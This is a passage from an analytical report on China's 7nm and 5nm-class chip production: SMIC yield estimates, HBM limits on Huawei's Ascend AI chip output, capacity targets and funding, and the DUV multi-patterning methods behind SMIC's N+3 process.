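The Poisson model gives only a rough estimate of yield. It underestimates the yield of large dies in two ways: real defects tend to cluster, which spoils fewer dies than the same number scattered evenly, and designers can switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. It can also overestimate yield, because a die free of defects may still run too slowly or need too much voltage, and poor overlay in multi-patterning can ruin a whole region of a wafer, however small the dies are.

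### What the yield reports are worth

Published yields for SMIC's AI chips mostly fall between 20% and 40%, and all of them rest on thin evidence.

In November 2024, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) put the 910C's yield at 20%, summarising a Commercial Times article that cited Reuters. According to Wccftech, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% about a year earlier, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. TrendForce adds from the same report that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

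The dates are hard to reconcile unless the yield doubled in the three months after November or the number in the November reports was already out of date.

Later accounts also describe low yields. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes poor and attributed this to immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. Tom's Hardware, writing about Cambricon's plans for 2026, reported that about four in five of its AI dies from SMIC missed their targets. The article compares this with yields above 60% in test runs of TSMC's 2nm process, but the comparison is fair only if the dies were of similar size, and test dies are often small.

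The Poisson formula can at least show whether the reports are compatible with one another. For a 665 mm² die, a yield of 20% implies 0.24 defects per cm² and a yield of 40% implies 0.14. At those defect densities, 140 mm² phone processors would yield 71% and 82% respectively. Epoch AI starts instead from an assumed 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, an earlier phone chip of 137 mm², which implies 0.26 defects per cm² and a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² die. The pessimistic reports about AI chips are therefore quite compatible with respectable yields for phone chips.

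The 910C yield figures may not even describe SMIC's production. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic dies inside the chip. A source who gave "the yield" of the 910C in early 2025 could have meant the yield of SMIC's dies or the share of finished packages that worked, regardless of who made the dies.

Rumours about SMIC's next node, 5nm, are even weaker evidence. One Chinese tipster, Fixed Focus Digital, put the yield at 60% to 70%. According to Wccftech, another tipster, Jukanlosreve, replied that the first had made the figure up, citing an undisclosed source in China.

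A reasonable assumption for SMIC's 7nm-class lines is about 0.2 defects per cm², though anything from 0.15 to 0.3 is quite possible. That range implies a yield between 14% and 37% for a 910C die, which makes any estimate of chip output very uncertain. N+3 may start near the worse end because its finest wiring takes more patterning steps than N+2's. But yields usually improve with practice, and going from 20% to 40% would double a line's output of AI chips without adding machines.

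### Why there are fewer AI chips than the wafers allow

Even a perfect count of working logic dies would have overstated China's output of AI chips in 2025, and probably in 2026 too, because the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited production more than the supply of logic dies did. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM.

Patel and colleagues counted 13 million HBM stacks that China had obtained from abroad by September 2025, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million of those arrived in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM in December 2024 and enforcing them. The whole stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025.

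After that Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

That last figure requires only a low yield. Five million 910Cs need 10 million dies, or about 830,000 a month, which SMIC could get from 60,000 wafers a month at a yield of 17%, though it would have no wafers left for phones. The gap between 300,000 and 5 million is so wide that logic output could fall far short of expectations and still not be the first constraint.

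Huawei did much better in 2026 than 300,000. Epoch AI divides its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025, by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

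The two forecasts of how many chips Chinese HBM can supply are close, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's forecast assumes fewer usable stacks for Huawei, however, because the 950DT needs only four stacks and the 910C needs eight. Patel and colleagues underestimated how long the foreign stockpile would last and Huawei's ability to design a chip that did not need HBM. They had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for running leading AI models at scale. Huawei aimed that chip, the 950PR, at prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input, because prefill depends more on computing speed than on memory speed.

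The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain part of the estimate. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, a generation behind the best HBM then in volume production, and planned to mass-produce it in 2026. By January TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described Chinese HBM as still in early verification, with mass production delayed. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* then relayed a Korean report that mass production within the year looked unlikely.

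TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports that by September CXMT had begun making the next version, HBM3E, on a small scale and planned to expand in 2027. That would be late for 2026 output, because Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip. If none of the 240,000 chips were finished by December, Huawei's total would be about 1.26 million.

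Prices suggest that memory was still scarce. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Chinese firms were buying HBM on the grey market at several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The price of the 950PR also rose by about 30% over the year, from 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, an HBM shortage can't fully explain the price rises. More expensive memory of other kinds, a shortage of logic dies, or strong demand could each account for the 950PR's increase.

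Estimates of past Ascend output differ as much as the wafer estimates do. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times put 2024 production at 200,000 chips, all 910Bs, with a plan for 400,000 in 2025. SemiAnalysis's figures were at least twice as high for both years, and Patel and colleagues called the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 agrees with SemiAnalysis's, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch AI takes some of its memory data from SemiAnalysis. The sales figures may be wrong by a factor of two, and a forecaster who uses them to calibrate SMIC's yield also needs to know which of the dies came from TSMC.

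Huawei's output in 2026 is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4% by computing power. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. The percentage's similarity to China's share of advanced wafers is a coincidence. It leaves out Cambricon and every AI chip designer outside China except Nvidia, and much of Huawei's output still contains foreign parts. If only the Ascends with Chinese HBM were counted, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be nearly 200 times Huawei's.

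Memory may not stay the main limit for long. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses that forecast to project that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028. Huawei could also pair more logic with each gigabyte of memory, which would use more of SMIC's wafer capacity per chip. Either change would make wafer capacity and yield matter more to China's AI output in 2028 than in 2026.

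## Checking the expansion plans and the money behind them

The wafer targets that forecasters quote come from unnamed insiders, bank analysts and company executives, and they deserve different amounts of trust. None comes from a published government plan, though the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) makes semiconductors a strategic priority, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026).

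### Who set the targets

In February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported a leaked goal of 100,000 wafers a month, due between February 2027 and February 2028. Only one of its two sources mentioned the goal of an additional 500,000 a month by 2030. "Additional" implies a total of about 600,000, although the Tom's Hardware headline gave it as half a million.

In an earlier leak, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026 and that Chinese chipmakers together wanted to triple the country's output of AI chips, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. The planned doubling is close to Morgan Stanley's forecast of a rise from 22,000 to 42,000 wpm. The tripling looks too optimistic, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, went from 800,000 AI chips to 1.5 million, which is less than double.

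UBS's figure of 150,000 to 160,000 wpm by the end of 2027 is an analyst's report of what people in the industry believed China was aiming for. If UBS's "advanced" means 28nm and below, as Tom's Hardware assumes, the figure could include Nikkei's 100,000 and the two would agree. If it means only 7nm and below, it is 50 to 60% higher than the goal Nikkei reported for almost the same date.

The only target attributed to a named executive is much smaller and covers all nodes. Zhao Haijun of SMIC said in February 2026 that the company would add about 40,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity that year. It added 8,000 in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), and its growth up to the third quarter was equivalent to about 34,000 over a full year, so Zhao's guidance was roughly right. Tom's Hardware expects the new capacity to go to older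 nodes rather than 7nm.

To reach the goal of 100,000 wpm by February 2028, China would need to add 55,000 to the central estimate of 45,000 for the end of 2026. That is about 47,000 a year, three times the growth of 2026 and more than SMIC adds each year across all its nodes. At Morgan Stanley's pace of 20,000 a year, China would reach 100,000 in late 2029. At SemiAnalysis's pace, which takes SMIC alone to 80,000 by the end of 2027, it could get there around the middle of 2028. China would therefore reach the goal late on either forecast, but the goal is not absurd.

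The goal of 500,000 wafers a month deserves very little weight in a forecast. If China did reach 100,000 in February 2028, it would then have to add about 176,000 every year until the end of 2030, roughly as much sub-10nm capacity as the whole world added in 2026. It is also hard to see who would buy the wafers, since Goldman Sachs's forecast of Chinese demand implies only about 280,000 a month in 2030. Perhaps the source was counting older nodes too, or passing on an ambition that nobody had costed.

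### The factories

SMIC has the only lines known to be in volume production. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis counts Shenzhen as part of SMIC's advanced network, along with the Shanghai and Beijing plants. SMIC also has reasons other than 7nm to expand. In August 2026 Zhao said that SMIC was revisiting its plans and might put more equipment into existing fabs, which TrendForce links to demand for the older kinds of chip that support AI processors. One family of power-management chips was already sold out through 2027. These older chips compete with 7nm for SMIC's floor space, engineers and budget.

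The most concrete addition is at Huali, the contract chipmaking arm of the Hua Hong Group. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) describes its 7nm project, citing four people. Research began in 2025 at Fab 6 in Shanghai, a plant that makes 22nm and 28nm logic chips. Huawei and SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, were collaborating on the project. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC after the US blacklisted it in 2023, was using the line to make a first prototype. Two of the four people said Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

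Reuters could not establish how Huali had developed the process. The licence from SMIC, which Ahmad and Wagner say covers both N+2 and N+3, would explain the speed. The two accounts are compatible, since Huawei, as SMIC's main customer, knows those processes well. But a licence does not include machines, and Huali still has to raise its own yield.

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered toolmakers to stop certain shipments to Fab 6 and a second site, Fab 8a, according to a Reuters report by Freifeld. Huali's website does not list Fab 8a, but Freifeld's sources believed it was under construction, which suggests that the group is planning for more than a few thousand wafers. Other sources told Freifeld that Huawei intended to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, which would give the new lines a large and patient customer. Hua Hong may also be able to replace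 the blocked tools with ones from China or other countries outside the United States.

A takeover within the group is easy to confuse with the 7nm project. In September 2026, Hua Hong's listed foundry company completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). TrendForce describes the deal as the purchase of Fab 5, where Huali makes chips at 40nm to 55nm. If so, the 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) that the listed company planned to raise alongside the deal may have little to do with 7nm, although Reuters says the money is for technological upgrades and research at Huali.

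Huawei-linked firms are the hardest part of the expansion to check. South Korean media reports relayed by DIGITIMES count seven firms with 11 fabs, but most of these firms do not make advanced logic. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), which draws on the Financial Times, lists SwaySure and Fujian Jinhua as memory makers and Si'En and Pengjin as makers of power chips. SwaySure's reported plan for 140,000 wafers a month is for DRAM, the main kind of working memory, according to *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*. Counting those wafers as logic would greatly inflate any estimate of China's logic capacity.

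PengXinWei, in Shenzhen, is a more plausible source of 7nm-class wafers, though descriptions of it differ. The Financial Times lists it as a maker of older logic chips. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, call it an advanced logic producer, and Nikkei Asia's sources describe it as a research base with pilot lines. Dongguan Guangmao, which dates only from late 2023, has the support of Huawei and the Dongguan city government and aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm.

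The Financial Times also reported in May 2025 that Huawei was building its own 7nm line at Guanlan, near its Shenzhen headquarters. The building was almost finished, but full operation was at least a year away because Huawei planned to rely on Chinese equipment not yet proven in production. A later Financial Times report described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, one due to start by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. The Standard notes that it was unclear who owned the three plants and that Huawei denied having plans for its own plants.

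Under that schedule, all three plants were to be running by the end of 2026. But in February, after the first deadline had passed, Nikkei's sources were still describing pilot lines and plans.

| Site | Reported plan | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC, in Shanghai, Beijing and perhaps Shenzhen | Double 7nm capacity in 2026 | Volume production |
| Huali Fab 6, Shanghai | A few thousand wpm by end of 2026 | Prototype chips, March 2026 |
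| Hua Hong Fab 8a | Unknown | Probably under construction, April 2026 |
| PengXinWei, Shenzhen | Unknown | Pilot lines, February 2026 |
| Dongguan Guangmao | Chips more advanced than 10nm | Not yet producing, February 2026 |
| Huawei-linked line, Guanlan | 7nm phone and AI chips | Nearly built, May 2025 |

The estimates for the end of 2026 include 5,000 wpm for Hua Hong. This is a guess that the group met its own schedule, since James reports that SMIC was still the only Chinese chipmaker at 7nm in August. If Hua Hong missed its schedule, the central estimate falls from 45,000 wpm to about 40,000.

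### The money

The state's main vehicle for chip investment is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. MERICS puts the fund's investments since 2014 at more than 686 billion yuan, or roughly $95 billion. The third phase is the largest and raised about $47.5 billion from state-owned investors in May 2024. It is meant for the whole semiconductor industry, so companies building 7nm lines have to compete for the money with memory makers, toolmakers and materials suppliers.

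Local governments add more, often for plants that won't make 7nm chips. In September 2026 state-owned investors in the city of Wuxi set up a vehicle to invest 6 billion yuan ($834 million) in a Hua Hong plant for a 20% stake, according to *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). The plant will make 55,000 wafers a month on "specialty" processes, the industry's term for those used to make power, sensor and similar chips, although the article calls Hua Hong's operations advanced. Shenzhen's fund for chip start-ups is smaller, at 5 billion yuan over ten years.

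SMIC planned capital spending of about $8.1 billion for 2026, according to Caixin's *SMIC Revenue Rises as Profit Slips on Expansion Costs* (2026). That is 87% of its 2025 revenue and far more than its 2025 net profit of $685 million, so SMIC cannot be paying for the expansion out of profit alone. New machines also add depreciation costs for years after SMIC buys them, and higher depreciation cut its gross margin to 19.2% at the end of 2025. But Ma reports that net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than double that of a year before.

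Huawei's network may have spent nearly as much. Patel and colleagues estimated that it bought $7.3 billion of foreign equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. Only three buyers in the world would have spent more. Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei received $30 billion in state funding in 2023. Both sums cover memory, packaging and optics as well as logic, so it is impossible to say how much went into 7nm.

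### Can China afford the targets?

An affordability test needs the capital cost of 1,000 wpm of 7nm-class capacity. SMIC does not publish one, but its total spending gives a starting point:

$8.1 billion ÷ 40 ≈ $200 million per 1,000 wpm

This is an average across all the nodes SMIC is expanding, and a 7nm line must cost more because each wafer passes through many more steps. The Wuxi plant indicates the cost of older capacity. If a 20% stake costs $834 million, all the plant's equity is worth about $4.2 billion, or $76 million per 1,000 wpm. Including borrowed money would raise that figure, perhaps to $150 million.

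Now suppose that half of SMIC's 40,000 new wafers are 7nm-class, which is roughly what the bank and SemiAnalysis forecasts imply. Taking the cost of the older half out of the total leaves:

with older capacity at $76 million: ($8.1 billion − $1.5 billion) ÷ 20 ≈ $330 million

with older capacity at $150 million: ($8.1 billion − $3.0 billion) ÷ 20 ≈ $255 million

A fair working figure is therefore about $300 million for each 1,000 wafers per month of capacity, with a range of $200 million to $400 million. This could be too high, because SMIC's budget includes tools it is buying early for later lines. It is probably too low for 5nm-class wafers, which need even more patterning.

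| Target | Capacity to add | At $200 million | At $300 million | At $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 wpm | 55,000 | $11 billion | $16.5 billion | $22 billion |
| 155,000 wpm (UBS) | 110,000 | $22 billion | $33 billion | $44 billion |
| A further 500,000 wpm | 500,000 | $100 billion | $150 billion | $200 billion |

The first two rows start from 45,000 wpm at the end of 2026. Starting from Nikkei's 20,000 instead would raise the central cost estimate for the 100,000 goal to $24 billion.

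China can afford 100,000 wpm. At $16.5 billion it would cost two years of SMIC's capital spending, or about a third of the Big Fund's third phase. UBS's target would take 70% of the third phase, which is a lot for one kind of chip but still feasible, because the state rarely pays for a whole factory. In Wuxi the city's 6 billion yuan covers only a fifth of the equity. (The pots of money overlap, however. State investors supply part of what SMIC spends, so adding the Big Fund to SMIC's budget would count some of it twice.)

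A further 500,000 wpm would cost three times as much as the Big Fund's third phase, and more than the fund has invested since 2014. Spread over the 34 months to the end of 2030, the cost is about $53 billion a year, more than six times SMIC's budget. The Chinese state might still be able to afford this. Five years of funding at the level that Patel and colleagues attribute to Huawei in 2023 would total $150 billion, and they consider the subsidies that advanced fabs need tiny compared with what China has given electric vehicles, steel and solar power. But $53 billion is also more than a third of what SEMI expects the world to spend on 300 mm fab equipment in 2026, and China could not buy that many machines while export controls apply, however much it spent.

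The cost of each wafer also depends on how fully a line is used. If SMIC writes off $300 million of equipment over five years (an assumption), depreciation is $5,000 per wafer on a line running at its full capacity of 1,000 wpm. At half capacity it is $10,000, which would use up most or all of a wafer price of $10,000 to $15,000. SMIC should have enough orders, since Liang and Li count 15 chip designers seeking its 7nm capacity, so a line is more likely to sit idle because a machine is missing.

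### Machines are the tighter limit

SMIC has already paid for equipment that it cannot use. Zhao said in February that the company had bought key tools early but might not yet have the supporting tools because of "external factors". More money would not have solved that. A lack of equipment, rather than funds, also held back the Guanlan line, which was waiting for proven tools, and Hua Hong, which was left looking for machines after the April letters to toolmakers. An executive at a foreign company that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that the remaining restrictions made it difficult for Chinese chipmakers to expand very quickly.

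Leaders of the Chinese industry also complain that the country spreads its money too thinly. A co-founder of SMIC, the leaders of the toolmaker Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean, and several academics made this case in the journal *Science and Technology Review* in February 2026, in an article that TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026) summarises. They called China's semiconductor industry "small, fragmented and weak", with more than 180 companies making equipment for wafer fabs and more than 100 developing design software. They noted that ASML mainly assembles parts from about 5,000 suppliers, and they wanted the state to pool money and people behind a Chinese equivalent during the 15th Five-Year Plan.

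Thirteen executives, probably an overlapping group, also proposed a five-year roadmap. According to TrendForce, citing Nikkei, they want Chinese companies to supply 80% of the country's chips by 2030, up from 33% in 2024. They also want stable production at 14nm and propose building and testing 7nm lines that use only Chinese equipment. The roadmap is a request from industry, not government policy, and Nikkei considers it uncertain whether China can meet the targets. The 80% target covers all chips, so China could make most of the progress towards it with older ones.

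The 7nm proposal bears more directly on the wafer targets. These executives have good reason to be ambitious when asking for state support, yet they hope only to have a 7nm line on trial by 2030. If they are right, fully domestic lines will produce few 7nm-class wafers before then. Nearly all of the 100,000 wafers would have to come from lines that still depend on imported machines, and adding another 500,000 by 2030 would take far more of those machines than China appears able to buy.

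## Making 7nm and 5nm-class chips without EUV

A fab's output depends on how many machines it has and how many times each wafer must pass through them. SMIC's advanced wafers need many passes because immersion DUV machines can't print their finest layers in a single exposure. This limit also determines how much further SMIC can shrink its chips without EUV.

### Why 80 nm is the practical limit

By the Rayleigh criterion, a single immersion DUV exposure can't print lines with a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) below about 71 nm, or a half-pitch below about 36 nm. This assumes that the process factor k1 is at its lowest possible value, 0.25. k1 has a minimum because the lines on the mask (the patterned plate) split the light into separate beams, and the angle between the beams widens as the lines get closer together. The lens has to collect at least two beams to form an image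 of the lines. Below the 71 nm limit it can collect only one, so the light reaches the wafer evenly and no lines are printed.

Engineers came close to this floor years ago. Semiconductor Digest shows lines printed at a half-pitch of 36.5 nm, or a k1 of 0.255. *Extending single-exposure patterning towards 38-nm half-pitch using 1.35 NA immersion* (Bouchoms, Engelen and colleagues, 2009) targets a slightly looser 38 nm. At such spacings only straight, parallel lines print well, while corners and line ends blur. A production process must also tolerate small errors in focus and exposure, so the practical minimum is a pitch of roughly 76 to 80 nm.

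Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 80 to 82 nm in three of the middle wiring layers of SMIC's N+3 chips, which fits the limit of a single DUV exposure. Chipmakers like to set the pitch of such layers at the smallest that one exposure can print.

### Dividing the spacing by two and by four

The simplest way past the limit is to split a layer's pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, then prints the lines in between. But the second exposure has to land almost exactly midway between the first lines, because any overlay error leaves the gaps uneven.

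Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) needs only one exposure to place all the lines:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film of even thickness.
3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain for every mandrel, and they are 40 nm apart.
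5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.
6. It uses further masks to cut the lines into separate pieces, because spacers form closed loops around the ends of the mandrels.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses the first spacers as new mandrels and repeats the coating and etching, which takes the lines from 80 nm apart to 20 nm. According to SemiWiki, which gives the same example, this is finer than any volume lithography tool could print directly, including the EUV machines of the time. All the wiring in N+3 is much coarser than 20 nm, so resolution alone doesn't stop SMIC.

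Small errors in the mandrels, however, carry through to the final lines. Suppose the mandrels are 20 nm wide and repeat every 80 nm, with a 20 nm spacer on each side. Removing a mandrel leaves a 20 nm gap, and the gap between neighbouring mandrels' spacers is also 20 nm (80 − 20 − 2 × 20). If the mandrels come out 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm. Engineers call this pitch walking, and according to SemiWiki, poor focus during the exposure can also cause it. SAQP uses a second film, which adds its own errors.

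Cutting the lines takes more masks than drawing them. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the patterning specialist chentfred analyses a layout from an SMIC patent application in which one mask defines the mandrels and up to four more make the cuts, for as many as five exposures in one layer. Each cut also has to land on the right wire. With wires 32.5 nm apart, a cut that lands 16 nm off target is about halfway to the next wire, and much smaller errors can still cause damage. Some processes reduce this risk by making alternate lines from different materials, so that an etch removes only one kind.

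Each extra exposure requires its own coating, developing, etching, cleaning and inspection, which add to the months a wafer already spends in the fab. Each step can also add defects. For illustration, if 50 extra steps each ruined one die in 200, together they would ruin 22% of the dies.

Those losses matter more than the direct cost of the exposures. *Cost modeling 22nm pitch patterning approaches* (2018) compared DUV and EUV routes to lines at a 22 nm pitch, where EUV also needs multi-patterning. It found similar costs per wafer pass when all yield losses were set to zero. EUV's advantage came from losing fewer chips and taking less time. At SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch, an EUV machine can print the lines in one exposure, perhaps with a second for the cuts, so its advantage should be larger.

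### What the teardown of N+3 found

N+3 is SMIC's third 7nm-class process, after N+1 and N+2. Ahmad and Wagner's laboratory cut thin slices from selected logic and memory regions of a Kirin 9030 and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. It cut in two directions because each shows only half of the wiring layers. For comparison, the laboratory did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, a small chip that TSMC makes on N6 for cheap phones.

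| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Finest wiring (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Next layer (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Several of the N+2 and N6 pitches are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give. The N+2 density is a rough estimate, scaled from N+3's density by the size of a cell, the small block from which designers build circuits.

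The pitches in the N+3 column indicate how SMIC patterned each layer. Double patterning is enough for M1 and M2 because it would need mandrels 76 and 80 nm apart, which a single exposure can just print. For M0, it would need mandrels 65 nm apart, below the 71 nm floor. SMIC must therefore use quadruple patterning there, with mandrels 130 nm apart, which are easy to print. The M0 wires also vary in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, as expected after two rounds of spacers. The transistors' fins, thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, appear to come from quadruple patterning too. N6's wiring needs at most double patterning.

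N+3's density comes partly from finer lines and partly from changes to the cell layout. SMIC places the electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do, and uses only two fins per transistor. N6 offers designers a two-fin version and a faster three-fin version, but the laboratory found only two-fin transistors in the Kirin. SMIC's fins are also taller for their width, at about 9.5 to 1 against 7.8 to 1 in N6. Tall, thin fins control the current better but are harder to make without damage or variation.

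The measurements come from only a few cuts, and they contain small errors. In the Helio chip, the laboratory measured a fin pitch of 34 nm, while published figures for the same family give 33 nm. It also measured about 43 nm for a wiring layer it takes to be 40 nm. N+3's 5% lead in density is no bigger than errors of this size, so the measurements support the conclusion that N+3 matches N6, but not that it is denser.

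N+3's products are much further behind in speed and energy use. A core in Apple's M1 processor from 2020 is 57% faster than the best core in the Kirin 9030 at a similar 4.5 watts, and the current M5 is 2.7 times as fast. The Kirin's mid-sized and small cores couldn't hold their rated top speeds in tests, which suggests a problem with heat, power or stability. A denser process would let Huawei use more transistors and run them at lower voltage.

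N+3's finest wiring is tighter than that of Intel's 18A partly because the two processes deliver power differently. In N+3, M0 also carries power, along rails 55 nm wide, so the signal wires have to fit in the remaining space. Intel moved the power supply to the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals and lets the wires sit further apart. 18A supports a 32 nm pitch, but Intel didn't need it for these chips. TechInsights, the firm that first identified N+3, dismisses the idea that the tighter pitch is a major advance in its commentary *Can't forecast?*, and puts SMIC six years behind the leaders, up from four in 2023.

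### Large dies and the price of a wafer

TechInsights doesn't consider N+3 viable for data-centre AI chips because it expects low yields on large dies. One of its analysts, Rajesh Krishnamurthy, had already warned of "significant yield challenges" from the tight metal pitch, in a comment quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

This argument is convincing for the 665 mm² dies of the Ascend 910C, whose yield could be as low as 14% at 0.3 defects per cm². It is weaker for the 400 mm² dies in Huawei's newer Ascends, where the same defect density would give a yield of 30%. Whether a yield is viable also depends on the buyer. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may accept a yield that would bankrupt a supplier in an open market.

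There is no public figure for what an advanced wafer costs SMIC to make, and the best-known number is for the price it charges. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times in 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC at 7nm and 5nm. SMIC's 7nm yield was reportedly less than a third of TSMC's.

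If customers pay by the wafer, SMIC's higher wafer price and lower yield multiply. At a 45% premium and a third of TSMC's yield, each working die would cost more than four times as much as TSMC's. At the same premium, but with the illustrative defect densities used earlier (0.2 per cm² for SMIC and 0.1 for its rivals), a 140 mm² phone processor would cost 1.7 times as much and a 665 mm² AI die 2.8 times as much.

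The premium could be higher or lower than SMIC's real cost disadvantage. SMIC can charge more because many of its customers have no other supplier, but state support also lets it sell below full cost. The 5nm price is particularly doubtful, since SMIC had no 5nm product on the market at the time. A SemiWiki forum post relaying a press report also puts the 5nm premium at 50%, with an expected yield of around 30%, but it may be repeating the same rumour.

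### N+4 and N+5

SMIC has published no plan for its next processes, so Ahmad and Wagner worked out what the company could still change and called the resulting hypothetical processes N+4 and N+5.

| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (hypothetical) | N+5 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
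| Comparable process | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Faster, less dense version of Intel 18A |
| Main new difficulty | – | Quadruple patterning in more layers | Wiring on the back of the wafer |

The first step towards N+4 would be to remove one of the five M0 wires that run through each cell, which would make the cell shorter but leave less room for connections. The two types of transistor in the cell would have to be closer together, as Intel and TSMC have managed in their processes. Tightening the gate pitch to 54 nm looks feasible, because Intel reached about the same pitch without EUV.

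The wiring above the cell is more difficult. M2 would have to shrink from 40 to about 35 nm. Double patterning would then need mandrels 70 nm apart, just under the optical limit, so M2 would need quadruple patterning and the extra cuts that come with it. M1 at 36 nm would need mandrels 72 nm apart, which is possible in theory but too tight for production. SMIC could avoid this by relaxing M1 to 54 nm, but designers would have less freedom to route wires.

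Each of these changes is plausible on its own, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error. That step took about two years. At the same pace, N+4 would appear in phones in late 2027, but since they expect it to take longer, 2028 or later is a better guess.

N+5 would require SMIC to move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, which means thinning the wafer, exposing contacts from behind and aligning new wiring with structures on the other side. The wiring on the front could then be spaced slightly farther apart, with M0 going back to about 34 nm. N+5 would still be about 11% less dense than the densest version of 18A, and Ahmad and Wagner don't expect it to compete on cost.

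A denser process can also reduce a fab's useful output. In June 2025 the consultant Sam Wang told Lapedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, that Huawei's chips might yield between 46% and 25% on a 7nm-class process and between 36% and 15% on a 5nm-class one. The higher figure in each pair presumably belongs to the phone processor and the lower to the large AI chip. Going from N+2 to N+4 would put about 49% more transistors on each wafer:

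phone processor: 1.49 × 36 ÷ 46 ≈ 1.17

large AI chip: 1.49 × 15 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.89

On Wang's estimates, an N+4 wafer would carry 17% more working transistors in phone chips but 11% fewer in large AI chips. Each wafer would also need more passes through the machines, so the same fab would make fewer of them. SMIC might still want the process for its speed and efficiency, and yields should improve with time. But reaching 5nm may not immediately increase China's AI computing power.

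Some specialists think DUV can go much further. *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, by chentfred, sketches a way to pattern nodes as advanced as 1nm with five DUV masks, where a fab with EUV would use one EUV mask and three DUV masks. chentfred prefers the DUV version for its cost, speed and availability. The sketch is useful evidence that optics alone don't stop DUV at 5nm. It is much weaker evidence about what SMIC can produce at a profit, because a mask count doesn't account for chips lost to misplaced cuts, uneven spacing and fragile structures.

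### No 5nm-class production so far

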